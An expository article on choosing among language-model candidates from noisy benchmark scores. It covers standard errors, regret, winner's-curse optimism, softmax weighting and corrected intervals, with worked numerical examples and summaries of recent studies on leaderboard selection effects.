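# Selecting among candidate models from noisy benchmark scores

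## What does a selector do with benchmark scores?

People who build with language models often have to choose one of several candidates for a product, such as three models from different suppliers, a run of checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in its training) or forty wordings of one prompt. They usually run every candidate on a benchmark, which is a collection of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and compare the scores. Statisticians call this task model selection, and it is much older than language models. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the practice of fitting a formula on one part of the data and checking it on another to a study by Larson in the early 1930s.

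A candidate is a model, checkpoint, prompt or whole configuration that the developer could deploy. The shortlist is the fixed set of K candidates under comparison, and the evaluation pool is the finite set of M test items available for scoring them. A selector is a rule that turns the K scores into K nonnegative weights that sum to one. Most developers use a selector without thinking of it as one when they pick the candidate with the highest score. This rule, called argmax or hard selection, gives that candidate weight one and the others weight zero. Softmax, the main alternative, spreads the weight smoothly across the candidates and gives more to those with higher scores.

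The comparison raises three questions: which candidate is best, how well the chosen one will do on new items, and how much either answer depends on how the items happened to be split. Lei calls the first model selection and the second risk estimation. The distinction matters because cross-validation, the standard method of repeatedly splitting the data, can estimate a model's error well and still keep picking the wrong model when two models perform almost equally well.

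### Where the choice comes up

Much of this choosing now happens inside automated searches, with no person looking at the individual scores. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe a step shared by prompt optimisers, self-editing agents and program-search systems. The system proposes a change to itself, scores the change on a finite set of tasks, and keeps it if it scores better than what it would replace. In their experiments, a small Qwen model rewrote its instruction four ways at a time, and the loop scored the rewrites on the same items in every generation. In the main study, these sets ranged from 16 to 256 items.

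Searches over harnesses work in the same way. A harness is the code around a model that determines what the model stores, retrieves and sees. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) gives figures for one such method, Meta-Harness, on text-classification tasks. An AI agent writes three new harnesses in each of 20 rounds. The search scores all 60 on the same 130 validation examples (items set aside for choosing between versions) and keeps the one with the highest score. The examples come from three datasets, the smallest of which contributes 30. Sets of this size are common where each item is expensive to run. In the command-line task of *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), the optimising model has 36 validation tasks to use before it picks one harness for a hidden test.

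### One choice, from items to decision

This example has three candidates, A, B and C, with true accuracies p_A = 0.30, p_B = 0.29 and p_C = 0.25. A candidate's true accuracy is the share of right answers it would give on an endless supply of similar items. Real developers don't know true accuracies, but fixing them here lets us compare any decision with the truth. A is the best, B is so close that the difference hardly matters, and C is clearly behind.

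The developer randomly splits an evaluation pool of 1,000 items into two halves. Each such split is a partition. The developer uses the 500 items in the scoring part only to set the weights, and the 500 in the held-out part only to measure performance once the weights are set. Each candidate's score s_k is the share of scoring items it answers correctly. Suppose the results are as in the table, where the softmax column uses a temperature of 0.02. The temperature controls how sharply softmax favours the top score.

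| Candidate | True accuracy p_k | Right answers out of 500 | Score s_k | Argmax weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 148 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.29 | 153 | 0.306 | 1 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.25 | 121 | 0.242 | 0 | 0.02 |

B leads by five items. A developer using argmax ships B. Softmax gives B the most weight and A more than a third, and the developer still has to decide how to use the weights.

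Each candidate then answers the other 500 items, which were held out, and gets a second score h_k. The weighted sum of the h_k measures the selector's performance on this partition. The second set of items matters because a candidate picked for its high score probably had some luck on the items that produced it, so that score would overstate its performance (a bias called optimism or the winner's curse). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built their reporting protocol, SIREN, on this sequence in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In their experiments, they split the pool in half ten times and average the ten weighted sums. They also require that the pool share no items with the search that produced the candidates, and that the shortlist stay frozen once scoring begins, because rewriting B after seeing its scores would make the pool part of the search.

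### Why the scores are noisy

A test set holds a finite number of items, and a different set of equally good items would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger unseen population of questions, and what one wants to know is the model's average over that population. With right-or-wrong marking, each item is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), the average of m independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/m, and the standard error of the score is the square root of that:

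SE = √(p(1 − p)/m)

For candidate A on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/500) = 0.0205. It is 0.0203 for B and 0.0194 for C, so 0.02 is close enough for all three. About 95 times in 100, a score falls within two standard errors of the true value, which for A means from 0.26 to 0.34. The gap between A and B is 0.01, or half a standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items m, so halving it takes four times as many items. For the 30-item dataset in the Meta-Harness search, where the finished harnesses reached about 17 percent on fresh items, the formula gives a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

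The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has many questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

A language model's answers are also random, because it normally draws each next word from a probability distribution. The same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Always taking the most probable word does not quite remove this variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced what remains mainly to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes with demand, which changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers,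 and the resulting small differences can alter the output.

When each candidate answers each item once, √(p(1 − p)/m) covers the noise from both the choice of questions and the drawing of answers, whose variances add. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance per item and the drawing of answers 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Having the model answer every question twice cuts the total by a third, and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. The proportions on real benchmarks have to be measured. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, for two models on the same questions, the noise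 from the answers is typically larger than the noise from the questions.

This matters most among models with similar scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports a check on leading models' saved answers to competition mathematics problems. Splitting the repeated answers into two halves and ranking the models on each half gave the same order in 24 of 32 comparisons and the opposite order in eight. The comparisons are not independent, because they share some answers, but a reversal rate of a quarter on the same questions is hard to dismiss.

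The partition adds variation of its own. Suppose every candidate's answers to all 1,000 items are already on file, so the questions and answers are fixed. Drawing a new random half as the scoring part still changes A's score, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m × (1 − m/M)), or about 0.0145. The factor 1 − m/M is there because a scoring part that included the whole pool would involve no random choice. Half of the variance behind A's standard error of 0.0205 therefore comes from which 1,000 items the developer happened to have, and the other half from how they were split. The developer can reduce the variance from the split as much as they like by repeating the split and averaging the scores, but only new items reduce the variance from the choice of items.

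So far each score has stood alone, but a choice depends on differences between scores. Candidates normally answer the same items, and items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, so their errors are correlated: an unlucky draw of hard questions pulls all the scores down together and does much less to their order. With ρ for the correlation between two candidates' marks, the standard error of the difference is

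SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

The difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.029 if ρ is zero and 0.020 if ρ is 0.5. A value near 0.5 is realistic. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that accounting for the shared questions cut the number of questions needed to tell two models apart by a median factor of 2.15. That reduction corresponds to a correlation slightly above 0.5.

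For simplicity, this section treats the errors of A, B and C as independent, which makes them somewhat harder to separate than three real candidates tested on shared items would be. By Kotawala's formula, a test with the conventional settings (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap) would need about 32,600 items to separate A from B if their errors are independent, and about 16,300 if ρ is 0.5. Few benchmarks are that large. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, is among the bigger ones with 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten did not meet the same standard.

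### Three uses of the weights

Argmax puts all the weight on one candidate, so the developer selects that one. With soft weights, such as 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, the developer must also choose among three ways of using them, which lead to different systems with different accuracies.

One option is to treat the weights as probabilities and deploy a single candidate at random. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021), a tutorial on the theory of weighted predictors, uses the term "randomized" for this. The expected accuracy is the weighted average of the true accuracies, 0.37 × 0.30 + 0.61 × 0.29 + 0.02 × 0.25, or about 0.293. A developer who draws once for all users gets 0.30, 0.29 or 0.25, with a 2% chance of deploying C. Drawing again for every request gives the same expected accuracy and makes the overall accuracy vary much less, but the product then behaves differently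 from one request to the next. Either way, only one candidate runs at a time.

The developer can also run all the candidates on every request and combine their outputs, which Alquier calls aggregation. *BEACON* (2026), a system for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, averages the confidence levels of several models, with weights proportional to each model's validation score. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers, the models can vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that when the models err independently, the best weight for a model of accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With these weights, one model with accuracy 0.9 outvotes five with accuracy 0.6. Neither method is easy to apply to essays or computer code, which have no obvious average.

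The accuracy of a blend depends on which items each member gets wrong, so the members' accuracies alone don't determine it. Alquier therefore treats the error of the blend and the average error of a random draw as separate quantities. If A, B and C in the example vote with weights 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, B outvotes the other two together on every item, so the blend has B's accuracy of 0.29. A random draw with the same weights has an average accuracy of 0.293.

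The developer may instead apply the weights to the reported scores alone, publishing the weighted sum of the held-out scores as a performance figure while shipping one candidate. This case is the easiest to misread, because the figure looks like a measurement of the shipped product. Zhang and colleagues state that the weighted sum is the expected score of a rule that deploys one candidate at random, which need not equal the performance of the configuration the search returned. The exact quantity that a reported number estimates is its reporting target. With the weights above, the mismatch is small, because the figure centres on 0.293 and the shipped candidate's accuracy is 0.30 if it is A and 0.29 if it is B. With nearly equal weights, the figure would centre on 0.28. A developer who shipped A would then understate its accuracy by 0.02, which is one standard error, and testing on more items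 would not close the gap.

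## What goes wrong when the top score is simply taken?

Argmax has two faults that are easy to confuse because the same noise causes both. It sometimes picks a candidate that is not the best, which makes the product less accurate. It also tends to overstate the accuracy of the candidate it picks, even when the pick is right. With candidates A, B and C, wrong picks reduce accuracy by less than half a point on average, while the winning score overstates the winner's accuracy by more than a point.

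### Picking the wrong candidate

A leads B by 0.01 in true accuracy, and the difference between their scores on 500 items has a standard error of 0.029. B scores higher when noise shifts that difference in its favour by more than 0.01, or 0.35 standard errors, which happens about 36% of the time under a normal distribution. Choosing the top score selects A in about 63 of 100 repetitions, B in 36, and C, which is five points behind A, in one. Statisticians call the 63% the probability of correct selection.

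Regret is the true accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the one chosen. Shipping B gives up 1 point and shipping C gives up 5, so the average regret is 0.36 × 1 + 0.0125 × 5, or about 0.42 points. A and B are close in true accuracy, so choosing B is a common mistake but loses little. Expected regret is largest at a moderate gap. For two candidates with a true gap d and a standard error s on the difference between their scores, it equals d × Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. This peaks at 0.17s, when d is about three quarters of s. On 500 items, the peak is half a point, at a gap of 2.2 points. At wider gaps each mistake loses more accuracy, but mistakes soon become rare.

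A guarantee is also available that holds whatever the true accuracies are. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, says that one candidate's score misses its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). The chance that any of K candidates misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(log(2K/δ)/(2m))

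Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, uses the same two steps to show that the largest error among k models is of order √(log k/n) on n items, provided that nobody chose the models by looking at earlier scores. So with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within ε of the truth, and then

p_best ≤ s_best + ε ≤ s_pick + ε ≤ p_pick + 2ε

The middle step holds because argmax picked the highest score. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. With three candidates, 500 items and δ = 0.05, that is 14 points, far above the developer's average loss of 0.42. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible accuracies and an unlucky draw. It is useful because of how it scales. Going from three candidates to 300 raises it only from 14 points to 19, while halving the bound takes four times as many items.

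Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) prove a sharper result for the average in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. Expected regret is never larger than the expected value of the largest error among the candidates. This is because the pick scored at least as high as the best candidate, so its error is larger by at least the regret, and the best candidate's error averages zero. The paper also proves that, for independent errors, this expected maximum is at most √((K − 1)/(2K)) times the square root of the summed error variances. For A, B and C, this bound is 2.0 points.

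Bechhofer, in a 1954 paper that Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) cite in *Valuing Winners* for the study of rankings, asked the question the other way round: how many observations does it take to pick well? His method, the start of a field called ranking and selection, asks the experimenter for two numbers. One is the smallest difference worth caring about, δ\*, and the other is the probability P\* with which the experimenter wants to pick the best candidate whenever it leads by at least δ\*. Gaps smaller than δ\* form the indifference zone, where the method promises nothing about which candidate wins. The hardest case outside the zone has every other candidate exactly δ\* behind the best, so the sample size has to be large enough for that case:

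n = (dσ/δ\*)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single mark, √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.46 for candidate A, and d depends on the number of candidates and on P\*. For three candidates and P\* = 0.95, d is 2.71. A developer who cares about differences of one point or more needs about 15,400 items per candidate, and one who cares only about differences of five points or more needs about 620. With ten candidates, d rises to 3.42 and the one-point case requires about 24,500 items per candidate. If the candidates answer the same items and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, these item counts halve.

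Bechhofer's method needs 15,400 items, less than half of the 32,600 that a conventional significance test would need to separate A from B. The test needs more because it must also guard against declaring a difference where there is none, while Bechhofer's method only has to be right 95% of the time when the difference is real. A developer who must ship one of the models usually needs only Bechhofer's guarantee, because if A and B are equally good, shipping either one does no harm.

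### Overstating the candidate picked

Each score is a true accuracy plus an error, s_k = p_k + Z_k, and optimism is how far the winning score exceeds the winner's true accuracy on average. In the simplest case all K candidates have the same true accuracy, and the winner is only the luckiest of them. The excess is then the largest of the K errors, and a short argument bounds its average. Treat each error as normal with standard deviation σ/√m. For any positive number λ,

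exp(λ·E[max Z]) ≤ E[exp(λ·max Z)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λZ_k)] = K·exp(λ²σ²/(2m))

The first step uses the fact that the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second replaces the largest of K positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

E[max Z] ≤ σ√(2 log K/m)

So optimism shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items and grows very slowly with the number of candidates. The formula gives an upper bound, which is loose when there are few candidates. For four independent candidates it gives 1.67 standard errors, while Hu and Tang note that the exact value is 1.03.

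If A, B and C all had a true accuracy of 30%, the top score would average 1.7 points too high. With their actual accuracies, the top score averages about 30.7%, and the candidate that argmax picks has an average true accuracy of 29.6%. The overstatement is smaller, at 1.15 points, because C rarely gets the top score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves more generally that differences among the candidates can only reduce the amount by which the expected top score exceeds the best candidate's accuracy.

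There are two true values with which one can compare the winning score, and authors differ over which they use. The score of 30.7% is 0.7 points above the accuracy of A, the best candidate, and 1.15 points above the average accuracy of the candidate picked. The difference is the regret of 0.42 points. Berman and colleagues state this as an identity, which holds in every single experiment:

(winning score − pick's true value) − (winning score − best true value) = regret

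Anyone who wants to know how the shipped product will do needs the comparison with the pick.

Viakhirev and colleagues found that choosing the language model configuration with the top score lost little accuracy, but that the score overstated how accurate the chosen configuration was. They ran one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight configurations, made by switching random sampling, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning on or off. They scored every configuration on thousands of items, treated the averages as true accuracies, and repeatedly drew small tests from those items. With 64 shared items from MMLU-Pro, the top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points. Regret, the gap in true accuracy between the best configuration and the chosen one, was 0.4 points, so the score overstated the chosen configuration's accuracy by 3.5 points. On the grade-school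 mathematics problems of GSM8K, the top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 1.1 points, and regret was 0.5 points.

Automated search loops increase the overstatement because they select repeatedly on the same items. In Hu and Tang's study, loops that selected on only 16 items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on fresh items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The validation scores of two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated gains by 26 and 7 points with 16 items. Part of the overstatement comes from the acceptance step, even when a loop considers only one rewrite at a time. If a rewrite is truly one standard error worse than the current prompt, it is accepted only when the error in its favour is larger than that. Hu and Tang calculate that the average error among such accepted rewrites is 1.53 standard errors. Later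 rewrites must then beat the accepted prompt's inflated score, which partly offsets the overstatement. The later gains in their loops were overstated by less than a model with fresh items would predict.

The problem also occurs outside machine learning. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two evaluated the chosen policy with a model fitted to data, which tends to overstate the policy's benefit for the same reason.

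### A larger search wins by searching

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, so it also distorts comparisons between teams. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation they call Study C. It compares two systems, A and B (unrelated to the candidates above), whose candidates all have the same true accuracy, about 0.596. System B always has three candidates, and system A has between 3 and 50. All the candidates answer the same 500 items, each system reports its top score, and the system with the higher one wins. The last column of the table, which is not part of the study, gives A's share of all the candidates.

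| Candidates in A | Overstatement of A's top score (points) | A declared winner | A's share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The last two columns nearly agree because, if all 53 candidates are equally good and face the same items, each has the same chance of the top score, and 50 of the 53 belong to A. Exact ties between the two systems probably explain the small shortfall in the third column. The result depends on the candidates being equally accurate, which Zhang and colleagues chose as a hard case. If B's candidates had been ten points better, A's extra candidates would have helped it very little.

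The overstatement in the table is well below the upper bound σ√(2 log K/m), which is 3.3 points for three candidates and 6.1 for 50. The gap arises partly because the bound is loose and partly because all candidates answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers every score at once.

In a second version, the two teams drew separate questions. The team with the larger shortlist won 71% of the time with 20 candidates against 5, and 88% with 100 against 5, where the counting argument would give 80% and 95%. Each team's draw of questions now raises or lowers the scores of all its candidates together, which adds luck that a team can't exploit by testing more candidates.

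Zhang and colleagues ran SIREN on the same data, and its estimates stayed within 0.4 points of the truth on average. No trial produced a winner, because the confidence intervals of the two systems always overlapped. That rule is much stricter than comparing two numbers, so the contrast with 94% somewhat favors SIREN. Overlapping intervals also do not show that two systems are equal.

### How many candidates are there really?

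Fifty wordings of one prompt rarely give fifty independent chances at a lucky score. If two candidates give the same answer to nearly every item, their errors move together, and the second adds little to the expected top score. Suppose the marks of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ. Each candidate's error is then the sum of a part shared by all candidates and a part of its own, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error of the score. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores equally and averages zero, so it neither changes the winner nor biases the winner's score. Among equally good candidates, the winner's score therefore overstates its performance, on average, by √(1 − ρ) times as much as it would with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the average overstatement for the best of 100 such candidates is about 0.8 standard errors, slightly less than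 for the best of three independent ones.

The *effective number* of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates this number for pools of 105 to 111 prompts, using three text-classification tasks and two small models. Two different estimators both gave roughly 1.5 to 3.5. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, with an effective number equal to 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for prompts written by hand and for paraphrases.

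These counts are hard to reconcile with the 8.8-point optimism reported in the same work for choosing among 100 prompts on 100 items. A right-or-wrong score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, and the top score among 3.5 independent draws would be too high by a little under one standard error, or less than 5 points. One explanation is that the estimator is based on overall similarity, and a pool that looks like two or three prompts in most respects may still contain enough small differences to produce a lucky winner. The counts are good evidence that prompts in a pool are highly redundant, but I would not put them into the formula for the expected maximum without checking the result on data.

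Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, count a set of correlated tries as the number of independent tries that would require the same winning margin. For 27 variants of one model, that number ranged from 5 to 19, depending on how similar the variants were.

They also found that the resemblance is easy to measure wrongly. In a family of fine-tuned Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 over all items pooled, but only 0.46 for the plain average of several benchmark scores, which the leaderboard uses to rank models. GSM8K, with 1,319 items, accounted for 91% of the noise in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it than on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 items. A developer who relied on the pooled figure would conclude that the variants offered few separate chances, when they offered many.

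Scoring all candidates on the same items makes the comparison fairer and also reduces optimism in the top score. Viakhirev and colleagues compared scoring every candidate on all of a fixed set of items with giving each candidate its own portion. Across their settings, sharing the items reduced optimism by a median factor of 4.9. However, with eight candidates, sharing the items takes eight times as many model runs as dividing them.

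### Unequal search on a public leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and their votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that the site let a small group of providers test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

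*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the site's scale corresponds to winning roughly 64% of votes. The paper also reports submitting several private variants to the real site, and found score gains even when the underlying models were identical or nearly so. Study C showed the same effect in simulation, where the provider with more tries got the higher score.

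Outsiders cannot correct for such a search, because they see neither the number of variants nor their correlation. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead loses statistical support, for each assumed correlation among the variants. They applied this to 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate ranking built on fixed test items. Even before any allowance for hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Of the other three, the third-ranked model's lead lost its support with three hidden variants, and the top model's lead held only if the hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.85.

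### Repairing the reported number

The simplest remedy is to report the selected model's score on held-out items. This score is right on average, but the held-out items can't be used for selection. In the example, picking on 500 items instead of all 1,000 raises average regret from about 0.32 points to 0.42, so the split lowers the pick's accuracy by about 0.1 points on average. The larger drawback is lower precision, since the reported score rests on only 500 items and has a standard error of 2 points.

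Single estimates from small held-out sets are even less reliable. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts of each loop on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by using every item for scoring. The developer picks a candidate on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. But the two halves may lead to different picks, as they do almost half the time with A, B and C. The average then describes how well the picking rule does with 500 items, not the accuracy of any single candidate. Its expected value is also lower than the best candidate's accuracy, by exactly the average regret.

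Corrected intervals keep the pick and its score but widen the margin of error. The oldest kind covers all K candidates at once, and therefore the winner. For three candidates, the Bonferroni correction replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with 2.39, which on 500 items widens the margin from 4.0 points to 4.9. This is wider than necessary if most candidates have no realistic chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a "zoom correction" that discounts candidates far behind the leader and returns to the ordinary interval when the leader is far ahead of all the others. It does not help in the example, because C would have to trail by about twice the margin before the method could leave it out.

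Such intervals are right in 95% of experiments overall, counting all winners together. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) aim for intervals that are right in 95% of the experiments that a particular candidate, say B, wins. This requirement is stronger because B needs luck to win, and the zoom correction did not meet it in their example. Older methods that meet it can produce extremely long intervals when the leaders are close. Bakshi and colleagues shorten the intervals by using softmax probabilities to add a small, controlled amount of randomness to the choice. This worsens the choice much less than holding out half the data does. Near-ties also cause problems for ordinary confidence intervals.

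Berman and colleagues compared several corrections on seven measures: bias, squared error and interval coverage, each judged against both the candidate picked and the best candidate, plus regret. No method won on all of them. When the options were equal or nearly so, cross-fitting had the least bias. Bootstrap corrections, which estimate the optimism by redrawing the data many times, often had low squared error when the differences were moderate. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score did best, since there was little luck to remove. Choosing by the uncorrected score was best for regret throughout, because regret depends only on which candidate the developer ships. Corrections also add variance, so a developer deciding whether to replace an existing product may find the corrected estimate too uncertain to justify a change that would have been an improvement.

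*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compares six ways of reporting the best prompt's score. Subtracting an amount based on the full number of prompts overshot so far that it did worse than no correction. Using the effective number instead matched or beat every other method on squared error. This ranking is more definite than that of Berman and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Berman and colleagues covered a wider range of gaps and used more measures. For near-tied candidates and a few hundred items, both comparisons support correcting the top score, but neither supports a correction that treats similar prompts as independent.

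### Has reuse spoiled the large benchmarks?

Repeated selection on the same items seems to have distorted benchmarks less than theory allows, even though thousands of researchers have consulted them for years. Each new model may depend on the scores of earlier ones, in which case the bound of order √(log K/m) no longer applies and scores could be badly inflated. Allouah and Duchi (2026) describe this gap between theory and evidence in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. Researchers who built fresh versions of well-known image benchmarks found that accuracy shifted but the relative progress of models largely survived, and a study of over one hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting.

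*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet one. Differences between the old and new images explain most of the fall, and the models ranked in the same order on the old and new test sets.

The good record of large benchmarks is partly due to their size. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Even the top score among 1,000 equally good, independent models would overstate that model's accuracy by only about 0.6 points. A prompt search scored on 16 items has a much larger standard error, so the good record of large benchmarks is no evidence that its scores are reliable.

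Blum and Hardt proposed a second explanation in 2015. Their Ladder algorithm reveals a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin, which limits how much anyone can learn about the test items. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements behave in much the same way. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more models can then be best at something. In their attacks on four language-model benchmarks, a program submitted thousands of random rules for routing questions between two models and used the feedback to build a final rule. The attacker took an undeserved first place on the reused items in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed every result except those that an earlier one had beaten on every criterion, and in 49% when it revealed only new records on a single overall score. These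 were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and it is an open question how often ordinary development comes close to them.

The reassuring evidence has two further gaps. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every compared model's settings on the test items, which is now common practice. A model can also memorize test items during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models could reproduce complete test questions together with reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. Scoring the selected model on a held-out part of the same benchmark would not reveal this problem, because the model may have seen those items too.

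## How does softmax turn scores into weights, and how should its temperature be set?

Softmax gives candidate k the weight

q_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where s_k is its score and τ is the temperature. The exponential keeps every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. Suppose that A, B and C score exactly their true accuracies on the 500 scoring items, so that the scores are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25. The table shows their weights at four temperatures.

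| Temperature τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.299 |
| 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.294 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.280 |

The ratio of two weights is simpler than the weights themselves, because the denominator cancels:

q_A/q_B = exp((s_A − s_B)/τ)

The ratio of two models' weights depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. At τ = 0.02, the gap of 0.01 between A and B gives 0.5, so A's weight is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times B's. Adding ten points to every score leaves the weights unchanged, and adding a fourth candidate shrinks the weights of A, B and C by the same factor.

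The temperature has the same units as the scores, so rescaling the scores without rescaling τ changes the weights. With τ = 1, scores of 30, 29 and 25 percent get weights of 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.01, whereas the same scores written as fractions got nearly equal weights. If the scores are counts of right answers (150, 145 and 125), τ = 1 gives A more than 99% of the weight. These two settings are equivalent to temperatures of 0.01 and 0.002 on the fraction scale. A published temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the scores. In SIREN's main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set τ = 1 on scores between 0 and 1, where a candidate with every answer right gets only 2.7 times the weight of one with every answer wrong.

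### A trade between score and spread

Softmax can be derived in several ways, which have different consequences for a developer who wants to use the same validation set again. One derivation starts from the average score Σ q_k s_k. If a high average is the only aim, the best weights are those of argmax. To spread the weight, the developer can add a reward for spreading it. The usual measure of spread is entropy, H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k, which is zero when one candidate has all the weight and log K when all K candidates have equal weights. The task is then to maximise

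Σ q_k s_k + τ·H(q)

Setting the derivative for each q_k to zero, with a multiplier μ that keeps the sum of the weights at one, gives s_k − τ(log q_k + 1) − μ = 0. Solving for q_k gives a constant times exp(s_k/τ), which is softmax. The temperature is the amount of average score that the developer will give up for one more unit of entropy. Murin and Ercan (2026) use this argument in *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* to blend filters that estimate how fast a signal is changing. They minimise an estimated error instead of maximising a score, which only changes the sign in the exponent.

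The maximum equals τ·log Σ exp(s_k/τ), a smooth version of the highest score known as log-sum-exp. In the example, it is 0.310 at τ = 0.02. *What Is the Softmax Function?* (2021) points out that softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp, so A's weight of 0.59 is also the rate at which the smooth maximum rises with A's score.

*Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* (Rigollet and Tsybakov, 2012) uses a more general form of the derivation. It replaces the entropy term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖π) = Σ q_k log(q_k/π_k), which measures how far the weights q are from a set of prior weights π. The resulting q_k is proportional to π_k·exp(s_k/τ), which reduces to ordinary softmax when the prior weights are equal. Suppose B is already in production and the developer gives it a prior weight of 0.5, with 0.25 each for A and C. At τ = 0.02 the weights become 0.44 for A,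 0.53 for B and 0.04 for C. B stays ahead because A's one-point lead is too small to overcome B's two-to-one prior advantage.

This form also shows what reusing a validation set costs. Write Z_k for the error in candidate k's score, as before. Because log-sum-exp is a maximum over all possible weights, every set of weights q satisfies, for any positive λ,

λ·Σ q_k Z_k ≤ KL(q‖π) + log Σ π_k exp(λZ_k)

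Averaging over repeated test sets and choosing the best λ gives a bound on optimism:

E[Σ q_k Z_k] ≤ σ√(2·E[KL(q‖π)]/m)

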